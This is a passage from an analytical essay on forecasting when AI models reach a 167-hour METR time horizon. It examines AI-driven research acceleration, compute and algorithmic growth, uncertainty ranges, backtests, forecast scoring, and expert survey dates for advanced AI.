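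popst adds that the Epoch index sped up at least 18 months before AI gave researchers much help. This is a good objection to crediting AI with the speed-up of 2024, and hence with most of the January forecast's 131 days. It counts for less against METR's estimate, because METR's comparison period starts in March 2024 and so already contains most of that earlier speed-up.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview may also have had a temporary cause. The model may have been larger, with more compute than the trend would suggest, in which case progress would slow again with later models. The essay found no reliable compute figures to test this. METR saw such figures inside Anthropic and ruled out faster compute growth as the cause of the overall acceleration, so its assessment is better evidence, though readers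 can't see the figures.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Even if AI did cause most of the speed-up, progress would not necessarily keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it would do so if every outside input, such as chips and human researchers, stopped growing. They consider a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency and calculate how much it raises the rate at which new improvements arrive. Part of the effect is direct, and often small, because good ideas get harder to find. The rest goes through AI: better algorithms make better models, which then help find more improvements. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

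direct effect + (efficiency's effect on AI capability × capability's effect on research) > 1

Growth slows down if the total is below 1 and is exponential if the total is exactly 1. With fixed inputs, a steady exponential trend would require a total of exactly 1, so past exponential growth is much easier to explain by growing inputs.

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch index. They estimate that each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% to meet the condition. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over 15 points, productivity would grow 3.6-fold at 9% per point and eightfold at 15%.

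They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but call this a rough calculation and note that the return per point has been rising. METR's later finding doesn't contradict this conclusion, because AI sped up research at Anthropic while chips, staff and money were also increasing. That requires much less feedback than acceleration without those increases.

Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI could get better at narrow research tasks without improving as fast at other work. METR's doubling likewise applies to well-specified tasks. Both results are therefore weaker evidence about the economy than about the January milestone, which also consists of tasks that a program can score.

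### Limits outside the data

METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, which just covers September 2027. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Past measurements can't show whether a bottleneck will appear, because they come from years when companies could keep increasing their compute.

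According to Cunningham and colleagues, electric power or capital could limit the supply. A shortage of memory chips would also limit it, because AI processors can't run without them. If any of these limits halved the growth rate of the horizon from the start of 2027, the January milestone would move from September 2027 to mid-May 2028. If the slowdown began in July 2027, the delay would be only about two months.

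Companies can also slow down on purpose, as they did in the training pauses of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A pause at one company has little effect on the forecast if a competitor is close behind, since any company's model can reach the milestone. If all of them stopped for three months, the date could slip by about three months, or by less if researchers kept improving their algorithms.

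### What has to grow until September 2027

A reader can turn the January forecast into a claim about inputs. The horizon has to become 31 times as long in 650 days. With Whitfill and colleagues' slope of 0.454, this takes about 2,000 times as much effective compute, or growth of about 71-fold a year. Each row of the table gives a combination that would be enough:

| Training compute, growth per year | Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year |
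|---|---|
| 2-fold | 35-fold |
| 4.5-fold | 16-fold |
| 10-fold | 7-fold |
| 20-fold | 3.5-fold |

If compute grows at its long-run rate of 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve at theirs of 3.5-fold, the milestone would arrive in late August 2028, almost a year after the forecast date. Someone who accepts the January date and expects compute to grow as before therefore has to explain why algorithms would improve 16-fold a year. Help from AI could be the reason, and so could reinforcement learning, if it lengthens horizons with less compute than the slope from Llama and Qwen suggests.

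Outsiders can partly check the compute column against chip sales, data centres and spending plans, but the algorithms column is much harder to check. Whitfill and colleagues give an interval of about twofold to 37-fold a year for past algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns that the companies could help resolve by publishing data.

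## How wide the range of dates should be

The forecaster has to decide how wide a range to put around the forecast date of early September 2027. The date can be wrong because of noise in the models' scores, the years of data included, the choice of models and statistical method, or random changes in future growth. METR's published intervals cover most of the noise in the scores but little of the other sources of error.

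### Noise in the scores

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Putting each end into the date formula gives

log2(10,020 / 729) = 3.78 doublings, or 495 days

log2(10,020 / 170) = 5.88 doublings, or 770 days

The milestone then arrives between early April 2027 and early January 2028, a spread of 275 days. In a note for METR (2026), one researcher says they have no idea whether the model's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

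The interval is wide because the result depends on few tasks. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that contained the best models' horizons for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours but solved none of the handful between two and four hours, so its fitted horizon was just under an hour.

The noise got worse with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the enlarged suite. METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or nearly 490 days at the January pace. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, which he remembered as 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

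Starting from the regression line instead of a single model removes only part of this noise, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises the whole line. The slope is also uncertain, with an interval of 107 to 161 days per doubling. If the errors in the starting horizon and the slope are independent, the combined 95% range runs from about late February 2027 to mid-March 2028. If Claude Opus 4.5's score was too high by chance, the errors aren't independent, because that score both raises the starting point and steepens the line.

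### Which years to include

METR published doubling times for three periods on both of its task suites. The table shows the dates each one implies, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the same suite (289 minutes on the original and 320 minutes on the enlarged one).

| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Date | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
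| 2019 | 195.8 days | late August 2028 | 196.5 days | late July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | mid-March 2028 | 130.8 days | early September 2027 |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | early June 2027 | 88.6 days | early February 2027 |

On the enlarged suite, the choice of period changes the date by almost 18 months, about twice the spread from Claude Opus 4.5's score. METR's interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, contains neither of the other two doubling times. The interval shows how much the doubling time might vary with a different set of tasks, assuming 2023 is the right year to start.

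A long period averages out chance differences between models, but it may mix years in which growth had different causes. A short period is more relevant if the pace has changed, but it contains fewer models. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it was based on only seven frontier models, and METR's January table gives no interval for the doubling time since 2024. Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improve faster is a reason to prefer the shorter periods, but it isn't strong enough to justify leaving out the 2028 date.

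Changing the task suite also moved the date by more than six months when the line was fitted to models released since 2023. METR explains that the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower horizons for the earlier models and higher ones for the later models make the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, in which case the two suites measure slightly different trends.

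### Models and methods

The fitting error that METR corrected in March 2026 had lengthened the horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones, which made the trend too steep. If the correction grows steadily from zero for the GPT-4 of March 2023 to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time rises from 131 to 137 days and the January milestone moves almost 11 weeks later, to mid-November 2027. Lowering the starting horizon alone delays it by six weeks.

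METR also tried 11 other ways of fitting the success rates. Its usual logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the curve shallower and lengthen the 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changes only improved its results. With the reasonable alternative fits, recent models' horizons were up to 35% shorter. Lowering the January starting point by 35% would delay the milestone by about 12 weeks.

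METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. Of these, a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian got better predictions still by letting difficulty rise unevenly with task length. Their horizons for the strongest models are close to METR's, but some of their estimates for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Several of these models are from the GPT-4 era, at the start of the trend since 2023, so they strongly affect its slope.

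The selection of tasks can matter as much as the curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' horizons by only 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect one model's result.

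Errors in the human times are harder to assess. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks in the suite have no usable human measurement, so METR relies on an expert's estimate instead. The share is far higher for the longest tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks on the list are probably shorter than METR thinks, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up at the top.

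METR tried to correct for this by adding extra noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. The results suggest that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon should be about 30% shorter, but METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. At the January pace, a 30% reduction in the starting horizon delays the forecast date by 67 days, and a 60% reduction delays it by 173. Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, treats the human times as exact and warns that the resulting intervals are too narrow.

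METR concludes that most reasonable changes lower recent horizons but keep them inside the existing intervals. This is more reassuring about any single model's horizon than about the trend, because a change that mainly shortens the newest horizons also lowers the estimated growth rate.

### When datasets agree

A second dataset can show whether the pace of growth is specific to METR's tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* repeats the analysis with 17 unusual machine-learning tasks. Four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores on every task, but nobody timed people doing them. Across ten AI models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8. Using that pace in the January forecast would move its date 11 weeks later, to around 20 November 2027.

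The dates from the two datasets differ much more if each uses its own horizons. WeirdML gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, three times METR's figure, and its trend reaches 167 hours in December 2026. But the benchmark's creator estimated the human times for three of the tasks, and those estimates were three to eight times lower than the language models' estimates. Adjusting all the times to match lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months and shortens the horizons by similar factors. The milestone then falls between about November 2027 and July 2028.

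Other data also give a different pace. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with the 143 days they found for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect that the time estimates for the easiest problems were too low, which would make the weaker models' horizons too short and growth too fast. If 70 days is right, the January date would move earlier, to early November 2026.

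Agreement between datasets narrows the range less if they share errors. If two estimates of the doubling time are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, averaging them reduces the standard deviation by 29%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 5%. METR and WeirdML test many of the same models over nearly the same years, and both use tasks that a program can score. Their agreement is good evidence that the growth isn't an artifact of METR's tasks, but it is weak evidence about the next two years, because any slowdown after the last measurement would make both forecasts wrong in the same direction.

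Forecasts of technology costs show the same problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares a version of Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, with Wright's law, in which they fall as cumulative production grows. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' errors had the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between the methods would have given a forecaster little reason to narrow the range.

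### The fitted line and the next model

A confidence interval for a fitted line shows where the true line might run. A prediction interval shows where a future measurement might fall, so it has to include the scatter of individual models around the line as well. If s is the standard deviation of that scatter, the two standard errors are

line: s × √(1/n + x²/S)

new model: s × √(1 + 1/n + x²/S)

Here n is the number of models, x is the distance of the forecast date from the average release date, and S is the sum of the models' squared distances from that average. Because of the x² term, both errors grow as the forecast date moves further beyond the data.

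METR's January table has 11 frontier models, released between March 2023 and November 2025. If they are evenly spaced and scatter around the trend line by half a doubling, as assumed earlier, the 95% confidence interval for the line in early September 2027, when the forecast horizon is 167 hours, runs from about 70 to 410 hours. The prediction interval for a model released that day runs from about 50 to 550 hours. With many more models, the confidence interval would shrink towards zero width, but the prediction interval would still include the scatter of individual models.

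Both formulas assume that the same line continues. Kwa and colleagues' 80% range for the one-month milestone is about two years wide, but it also leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about real-world tasks, which they say account for most of their uncertainty.

A high R² doesn't justify a narrow range either. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for, and a steep trend produces a lot of variation. The horizon doubled about 13 times between GPT-2 (two seconds) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes). If models were typically a whole doubling off the line, R² would still be about 0.94, because one doubling is small compared with 13. Over half the period, R² would fall to about 0.78 with misses of the same size.

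R² also measures only the fit to past data. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites several studies in which prediction intervals based on the distances between past data and the fitted curve turned out too narrow.

### Random changes in growth

Farmer and Lafond studied the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. They treat progress as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the quantity, then

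y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the shock is a random amount with a standard deviation of K. In an ordinary regression, a model that lands above the line doesn't change the forecast for the next one, which should still fall near the line. In a random walk, later growth starts from the higher level. The January forecast should start from the line if the model above it was lucky on the test, and from the model's own level if it was a real advance.

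A forecaster who estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead faces two errors. The τ future shocks each have a variance of K², so together they contribute K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. An error in the drift repeats every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. Adding the two gives

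variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when τ equals m. When a forecast reaches further ahead than its data go back, the error in the growth rate is the larger part.

The trend behind the January forecast covers about three years, so m is 3. The table also assumes that K is one doubling a year, compared with average growth of 2.8 doublings.

| | Two years ahead | Five years ahead |
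|---|---|---|
| Future shocks (τ) | 2 | 5 |
| Error in the growth rate (τ²/m) | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| Total variance | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| Standard deviation | 1.8 doublings | 3.7 doublings |
| 80% range for the horizon | 5 times shorter or longer than forecast | 26 times shorter or longer than forecast |

Six years of data would reduce the total variance to 2.7 for a two-year forecast and 9.2 for a five-year forecast. Extra history helps the five-year forecast more, if the older data still fit the current process.

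The value of K is a guess, because three yearly changes are too few to measure it. Estimating K from the same m changes multiplies the expected squared error by a further (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is infinite when m is 3. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily, and the yearly change in transistor prices had a standard deviation of about half its average. The same ratio would make K about 1.3 doublings for the time horizon, so a value of one isn't especially pessimistic.

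With K at one doubling, the chance that the horizon has reached 167 hours is 10% in early February 2027, 50% in early September 2027 and 90% in early October 2028. The 80% range is 20 months wide and extends further on the late side because the uncertainty grows with time. Adding the noise in Claude Opus 4.5's score would increase the standard deviation at the central date by only about 5%, because the variances of independent errors add. A better test of that model would therefore barely narrow the range.

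The true range may be wider still. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. The squared errors of real forecasts were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. Doubling the variance widens the 80% range for the January milestone to run from early December 2026 to early July 2029. Even for solar panels, with 33 years of data and prices falling about 10% a year, their method gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013.

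All 53 technologies are products with a price, and nobody has shown that time horizons follow the same kind of random walk. Prices can also rise, whereas the best measured horizon can't fall when a weaker model comes out. But a forecaster who rejects the random walk still needs to allow for changes of pace. METR's doubling times, which range from 89 to 197 days depending on the period, are hard to reconcile with a range of dates only nine months wide.

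## Testing the forecast against outcomes

The January milestone can be reached only once. If a model reaches a 167-hour horizon in June 2027, three months before the forecast date, readers will have waited 17 months for one result and won't know from it whether the method is biased or the miss was due to chance.

Forecasters can test the method in two ways before September 2027, the forecast date for the milestone. They can run a backtest, which applies the method only to data up to a past date and compares its forecast with what followed. They can also compare new measurements with the horizon the curve implies for each day before the milestone, such as 10 hours 40 minutes in early April 2026. Neither test covers the milestone itself, so a curve that has been right up to 40 hours can still be wrong about 167 hours.

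### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a probability forecast and its outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Claiming certainty would give 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, stating 70% would average 0.42 and claiming certainty 0.30, so forecasters would score better by exaggerating.

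Forecasters can score a forecast of a quantity, such as the horizon on a given day, with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual result. Suppose two forecasts of the horizon have the same central estimate, but one has a standard deviation of half a doubling and the other of a whole doubling. The narrower forecast gives twice as much density as the wider one to a result at the central estimate, but only about 1/200 as much to a result two doublings away.

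A single score means little. For example, anyone who gives the January milestone a 50% chance of arriving by early September 2027 will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not it arrives. Calibration also takes many forecasts to judge. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 12% chance that six or fewer of ten independent outcomes will fall inside their 80% ranges. Calibration alone isn't enough, because very vague forecasts can also be well calibrated.

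Nguyen and Fithian use several proper scoring rules to compare ways of estimating horizons. They test how well each method predicts success on tasks left out of the fit, which shows how well it describes existing models. To test a forecast, a forecaster also needs to leave later models out of the fit.

### A backtest from February 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 and has a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's enlarged suite. Suppose a forecaster had extended it at the 207-day doubling time of Kwa and colleagues until 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. That is 346 days:

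60 × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes

METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes, nearly four times the forecast, so the forecast was 1.9 doublings too low. Noise in the measurement is unlikely to explain the miss, since even the lower end of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, is 1.7 times the forecast. A change of pace could explain it more easily. In the random walk described earlier, with yearly shocks of one doubling and six years of past data, the miss falls outside the 80% range but inside the 95% range.

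Forecasting each model from the one before shows when the trend fell behind:

| Starting model | Next model | Forecast | Measured | Miss in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 71 min | 121 min | 0.77 |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 177 min | 214 min | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 308 min | 320 min | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 409 min | 719 min | 0.81 |

More than 80% of the total miss comes from o3 and Claude Opus 4.6. A forecaster who checked in November 2025 would have found the latest model almost exactly on the trend. All four misses are in the same direction, but that would happen one time in eight if misses were equally likely in either direction.

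A doubling time of four months would have given about 430 minutes, still 40% too low. But Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 431 minutes when measured without METR's public tasks, which almost exactly matches the four-month forecast.

Choosing the growth rate after seeing the result doesn't test a forecast, because a curve with one free number can always be made to match one later result. Here, a doubling time of 97 days would match the 719 minutes exactly. The result therefore doesn't show that the forecaster should have used a doubling time of four months. A faster rate was defensible in March 2025, because Kwa and colleagues had reported faster growth among recent models, but the forecaster would have had to write it down then. A fair backtest fixes a rule for choosing the growth rate, such as fitting only the last two years, and applies that rule at every past date.

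The 207-day forecast is an imperfect test too. The regression behind it includes o3, which came out in April 2025, so the forecaster couldn't have known the exact figure in February. The 60-minute figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from the suite that METR introduced in January 2026. On the original suite, the figure was 56 minutes.

### Baselines and skill

Whether a miss of 1.9 doublings is bad depends on how well a baseline forecast would have done, meaning a deliberately simple forecast that a more elaborate one should beat. The simplest baseline assumes no change, which leaves the horizon at 60 minutes. Another assumes that the last growth rate continues. METR's January table gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes, so the horizon doubled 4.1 times in the 713 days up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or once every 174 days.

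| Forecast made from February 2025 | Horizon on 5 February 2026 | Miss in doublings | Squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 min | 3.58 | 12.84 |
| Doubling every 207 days | 191 min | 1.91 | 3.65 |
| Growth since GPT-4 continued | 238 min | 1.59 | 2.54 |

A skill score expresses the comparison as a single number:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the baseline)

A forecast's skill is 1 minus the ratio of its squared misses to the baseline's. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one as accurate as the baseline has 0, and a less accurate one has a negative score. The 207-day forecast has a skill of 1 − 3.65/12.84 = 0.72 against a baseline of no change, and 1 − 3.65/2.54 = −0.44 against a baseline of continued growth since GPT-4.

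The negative score depends on data that nobody had at the time. On METR's original suite, the same GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes, which implies a doubling every 211 days. A forecaster who continued that growth in February 2025 would have made almost the same forecast as the 207-day trend. The baseline scores better only because METR later lowered its estimate for GPT-4. Economists have the same problem with revised statistics when they backtest forecasts of growth or employment, and the remedy is to keep the figures as first published.

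Likelihoodists require a rival to compare a forecast with. A baseline can be that rival if it comes with a range, because it then gives the result a probability that can be compared with the forecast's. If each forecast has a standard deviation of one doubling, a result of 719 minutes favours the 207-day trend over no change by about 100 to one, and favours continued growth since GPT-4 over the 207-day trend by less than two to one.

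Nobody in 2025 believed that progress had stopped, so beating a no-change forecast shows little more than that the horizon kept growing. Continued growth is a more serious baseline, but it can't test the January forecast, which simply continues the growth rate since 2023 and so has zero skill against that baseline by definition. Continued growth is more useful for testing elaborate forecasts, such as a superexponential curve, which must beat it to justify their extra assumptions.

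### The January forecast so far

METR has measured several models since January 2026. The table compares these measurements with the January forecast and with forecasts based on METR's doubling times for the other two periods. All the forecasts start from Claude Opus 4.5. They are for each model's release date, except that those for Claude Mythos Preview are for 8 May, the day METR added it to its chart, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol are for late June, when METR reported on it.

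| Model | 207 days | 131 days (January forecast) | 89 days | METR's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.8 h | 7.8 h | 9.4 h | 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9.3 h | 12.8 h | 19.4 h | at least 16 h (8.5 to 55 h) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.9 h | 16.5 h | 28 h | 11.3 h (5 to 40 h) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14 h | 24 h | 49 h | about 40 h, second-hand |

The slowest pace is the long-run estimate of Kwa and colleagues, which differs little from the 197 days in METR's January table.

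For each of the first three models, METR's interval contains all three forecasts. The January forecast has therefore passed three checks that it could hardly have failed, but so have the other two forecasts, whose dates for the milestone are about 19 months apart. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as writing of the Claude Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The next result was just as hard to interpret, since only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. GPT-5.6 Sol's low figure is weak evidence against any of the forecasts, because they concern the best model available and Claude Mythos Preview had already tested higher.

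GPT-6 Astra's result distinguishes between the forecasts better. The model reportedly reached 40 hours in early September 2026, about 14 weeks before the January curve reaches that level, around 10 December. If results scatter around the trend by half a doubling, this result favours a doubling time of 131 days over 207 by nearly 40 to one, and 89 days over 131 by less than three to one. But the 40-hour figure became public through press reports, and the update by Kinniment and colleagues uses a different task suite, in which the human times are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes.

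Missing measurements may also bias the comparison. METR publishes a model's horizon only when it is confident in the estimate, and in August 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon. If the strongest models are the hardest to measure, the published horizons will make progress look slower than it is.

### What forecasters expected for 2026

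On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. She explains in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and that she went higher because recent growth might be faster.

Her median was close to what the data published at the time implied. On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes, and time horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. Extending that trend from Opus 4.5 gives 26 hours on 31 December. Two weeks after her forecast, METR published the enlarged suite, and the same calculation gave 45 hours, which was above her 80th percentile.

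Cotra then withdrew the forecast because of Claude Opus 4.6's results. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra wrote that she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. If GPT-6 Astra had a 40-hour horizon in early September and horizons double every 3.6 months, the trend reaches about 85 hours on 31 December. Her first median would then be nearly two doublings too low and her second guess slightly too high.

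METR's own staff were cautious too. In an informal poll in late 2025, they gave an average chance of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 (12 respondents) and 29% that it would pass 32 hours (10 respondents). If the November result counts, both events have happened, and the Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.50. The average of 0.30 is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to both. The questions applied only if METR was still reporting a comparable measure, and the staff put the chance that the poll could be settled at only around 60%. That doubt was well founded, because the suite is new and most of the human times are estimates.

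A year earlier, some expectations had been too high. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, writes that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings shorter. His forecast for 2026 seems to have been too low. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, while METR's assessment of Anthropic found that the pace had roughly doubled, though METR doesn't attribute all of the increase to AI.

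### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario mostly predicted faster progress than actually occurred. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. A year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months at 65% of its pace and 16 months at 75%.

In August 2025, critics thought they had stronger evidence against the scenario. tdo (2025) reported in a LessWrong thread, *tdko's Shortform*, that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter called β-redex pointed out that the scenario's superexponential curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, and didn't see how any model could get there in time. No model did, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite, so the curve was almost nine times too high.

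The forecast looks much more accurate when its error is measured in calendar time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows METR's chart, in which Claude Mythos Preview reaches an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, only months after the predicted date. On a steep curve, a large error in the horizon can be a small error in the date, so forecasts of a date should also be scored by how many months they miss by. The Mythos Preview result is uncertain, however, because METR has a limited supply of long tasks.

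The choice of measure matters even more. Naam finds that the original scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks inside AI companies by a factor of more than 100. He also acknowledges that the scenario uses METR's task lengths and states that real work might differ a lot. His comparison is a good reason not to read those task lengths as real working time, but it doesn't test the scenario's actual forecast. Mowshowitz, by contrast, considers the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. Naming the measure in advance prevents a forecaster from later choosing the one that gives the most favorable result.

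### Why the forecasts are not separate tests

Cotra's forecast, the METR staff's forecasts and the logistic curve of Ge and colleagues were all too low for the same quantity in the same year. All of them relied on METR's data up to late 2025 and missed the same faster growth in 2026, so they are not three independent signs that forecasters underestimate AI. The two poll questions overlap even more, since a horizon above 32 hours is also above 16.

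If the errors of five forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, the five together provide about as much information about forecasters' average bias as 1.2 independent forecasts. Forecasts made in different years help more. The disappointment of August 2025 and the surprise of February 2026 were in opposite directions, which is evidence against a simple rule such as always moving the date forward.

### Backtests on other technologies

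Few AI forecasts have known outcomes, so it helps to look at other technologies. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues backtested six forecasting formulas on the costs of 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They fitted each formula to the early part of each cost series, forecast the later part, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

Wright's law, based on cumulative production, was the most accurate, and Moore's law, based on time alone, was nearly as accurate. The two laws give nearly the same forecast when production grows exponentially, as it had tended to do. Each further year of a forecast added more error, measured on a logarithmic scale, than the year before.

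These results make simple exponential extrapolation a respectable baseline, but they probably overstate its reliability. Long cost records tend to exist for products that companies kept making and improving, so technologies that stalled early are likely to be missing. The units in these records, such as a kilowatt-hour or a tonne of a chemical, also stay the same for decades, whereas METR has changed its task suite twice in one year.

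The near tie between the two laws also limits what a backtest can show about the causes of AI progress. Training compute has grown roughly exponentially, so a forecast based on compute and one based only on the date would have made similar predictions for most of the past decade. Backtests can clearly distinguish the two only once compute grows at a different rate.

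## How expert surveys and compute-based models date AI milestones

The January forecast extends a single series of measurements. Other forecasters ask AI researchers for dates, or estimate how much computing power a capability needs and when companies will be able to afford it. Most of their milestones, such as machines that outperform people at everything, are broader than month-long software tasks, so their dates can't be compared directly with September 2027.

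### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading conferences and journals. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to consider only feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continued without major disruption.

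Half of the respondents name the years by which they think the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half give probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a flexible curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three answers. They then average the curves, so the combined probability for 2040 is the mean of the individual probabilities for 2040. The published date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

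Averaging probabilities gives a different result from averaging dates. Suppose three respondents each expect a constant chance of arrival each year, which is the simplest gamma curve, and their 50% dates are 5, 20 and 200 years away. The dates average 75 years, but the average of their probability curves crosses 50% after about 20. It reaches 10% after only two years, mostly because of the most optimistic respondent, and 90% after almost 350 years, because of the most sceptical one.

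The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. That figure alone doesn't show whether a tenth of the researchers were nearly certain of this or most thought it unlikely but possible.

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports the new dates:

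| Survey | High-level machine intelligence, 50% date | Full automation of labor, 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the 2016 survey, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061. It barely changed over the next six years, then shifted by 18 years in about two and a half years.

### A gap of 56 years

The last column comes from a separate group of respondents, who estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the two groups' answers are more than half a century apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why.

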